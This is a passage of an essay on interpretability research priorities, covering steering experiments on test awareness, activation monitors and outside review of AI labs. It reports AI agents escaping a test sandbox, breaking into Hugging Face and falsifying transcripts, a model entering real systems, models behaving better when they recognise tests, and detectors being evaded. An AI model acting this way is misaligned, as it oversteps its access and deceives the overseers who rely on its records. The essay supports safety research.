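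After steering, the model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it began to misbehave. It misbehaved between 0 and 5% of the time for most settings, and 8 or 9% at worst. Even the worst rate was below that of the previous model, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. Random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disturbing the network. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that it had been scheming.

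This result was useful because the behavioural test alone gave a rate of zero, which would have made the model look safer than it may be. It also fits the DeepMind team's preference for simple methods. The method is much closer to representation engineering than to reverse-engineering, and it didn't require a list of the model's features or a map of its circuits.

The experiment does not establish what the directions represent. A direction made from two sentences contains everything that differs between them, which could include the model's general expectations about fiction. Steering away from it might have made the model less suspicious or less inclined to behave like the hero of a story. Either would explain why the misbehaviour returned, and the comparison with random directions does not show which is correct. The highest rate comes from the most extreme of several settings, so it probably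 exaggerates the typical effect.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year after DeepMind's did. In the team's update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that its priorities have shifted substantially towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The team also increasingly studies models at other levels of abstraction and continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

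One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

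Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment came four weeks before the start of 2027, the year by which Amodei had hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems.

Reliability is hard to achieve partly because there are so many conversations to check. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real computer systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents. A monitor that raised a false alarm on only 0.1% of the 481 million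 transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms. This search used only text, but an activation monitor would have the same problem. A monitor can also fail because a model has learned to evade it. Henry cites work by Bailey and others, who made one detector miss every case, although they needed access to the detector or control over the model's training.

Such incidents are another reason for the team's change of direction. All four happened while the same outside partner was testing Claude's hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. A transcript can show which systems Claude entered, but it is weaker evidence of whether Claude believed those systems were simulated, which affects how worried people should be. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model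 was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced it, and considers these natural questions for interpretability.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better forgeries. METR could not run the main model involved, and its 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

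Henry takes this as a reason to build tools that don't rely on what agents write. But the incident also supports the case for simple methods. OpenAI stated that its ordinary monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the monitor had been running.

### Does measuring progress crowd out understanding?

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will produce better scores but little knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that research can succeed either by teaching people something true about a model or by improving a chosen measurement. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and under the pragmatic approach, researchers who do it must compete with people who only adjust prompts or outputs. The blogger expects that, over time, only the projects that happen to win this competition will survive,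 whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

The autoencoders that turn activations into text are yogesh's main example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain invented details and that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description. yogesh concludes that the tool explains nothing about the model's mechanism and may mislead people who use it for safety. The criticism about mechanism is fair, since the tool uses one opaque network to describe the activations of another, but the warning about safety is too pessimistic given the results so far. The tool led researchers to the mistranslated training examples behind Claude's unexpected answers in Russian, and on a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators using it did better than those using other methods.

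A reader of the DeepMind post objected more generally, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have described the practical effects of their theories before developing them, and that considering only plans that might produce results within ten years would not have helped. Anthropic's team now looks at most 18 months ahead for much of its work.

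The comparison is biased, because people remember Newton and forget the many curious investigators who found nothing. Still, the history of interpretability offers some support for it. Nanda's study of clock arithmetic solved no practical problem, since addition doesn't require a neural network, and it would probably have done badly on any proxy task. But it gave later researchers a case where they could compare explanations with known mathematics, and eventually with proofs.

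The DeepMind team can answer that researchers may still follow their curiosity, provided the project ends with a test. Whether that is enough depends on how strict the test is. A project that revealed a real mechanism but didn't outperform any simple method might count as a failure, even though a later project could need that finding.

Cammarata is among those who still want to understand the whole network. He recommends what he calls "rapid normal science", in which researchers study neurons and their connections directly, watch data flow through the network, and have AI agents run large-scale experiments to test the explanations. This would address one practical reason for giving up on understanding the whole network, which is that people needed months to trace a single behaviour. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that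 OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This interest suggests that the laboratories have not all settled on short-term uses, though it is not evidence that the research is right.

### Useful tools and true explanations

A company that uses a monitor every day has some reason to think it is worth running. Daily use therefore provides evidence of usefulness that laboratory experiments can't, especially if the monitor catches problems that other methods miss. To measure the benefit, the company would compare investigators who have the monitor with equally skilled investigators who don't, and count false alarms as well as successes.

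A tool can be useful even if the explanation of how it works is false. Suppose a bank trains a detector on its network's activations to find fraudulent applications, and it catches 90% of them. Nearly all the fraudulent applications in the bank's data arrived at night, and the detector responds to the time of day, but the bank's engineers say they have found the network's "fraud feature". The detector remains useful as long as fraudsters keep applying at night. The bank would discover the mistake only if fraudulent applications began to arrive during the day, or if somebody changed the time on an honest application and the detector flagged it.

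An explanation can also be true but almost useless, such as a complete trace of a network's calculation. People who judge an explanation only by its usefulness may therefore accept the fraud feature and reject the trace.

Successful use of an explanation is better evidence that it is true when a false explanation would be unlikely to succeed. In the case of the Russian answers, for example, a wrong description would have been unlikely to lead researchers to the faulty training data. The steering experiment is weaker evidence that the model represents "this is a test", because other interpretations of the same direction predict the same result.

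Páez and others who treat understanding as successful use might see less need to separate the two. But they would still have to say which uses count, and a monitor that stops working with the next model or kind of attack gives people limited understanding.

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own models and tools. They choose which successes to publish, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. DeepMind's negative results and Anthropic's statement that its monitors are not a primary line of defence are more credible because neither company had much to gain from publishing them.

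Outsiders have only begun to check such reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR in October 2026, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of that report and could not examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The company has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its next review.
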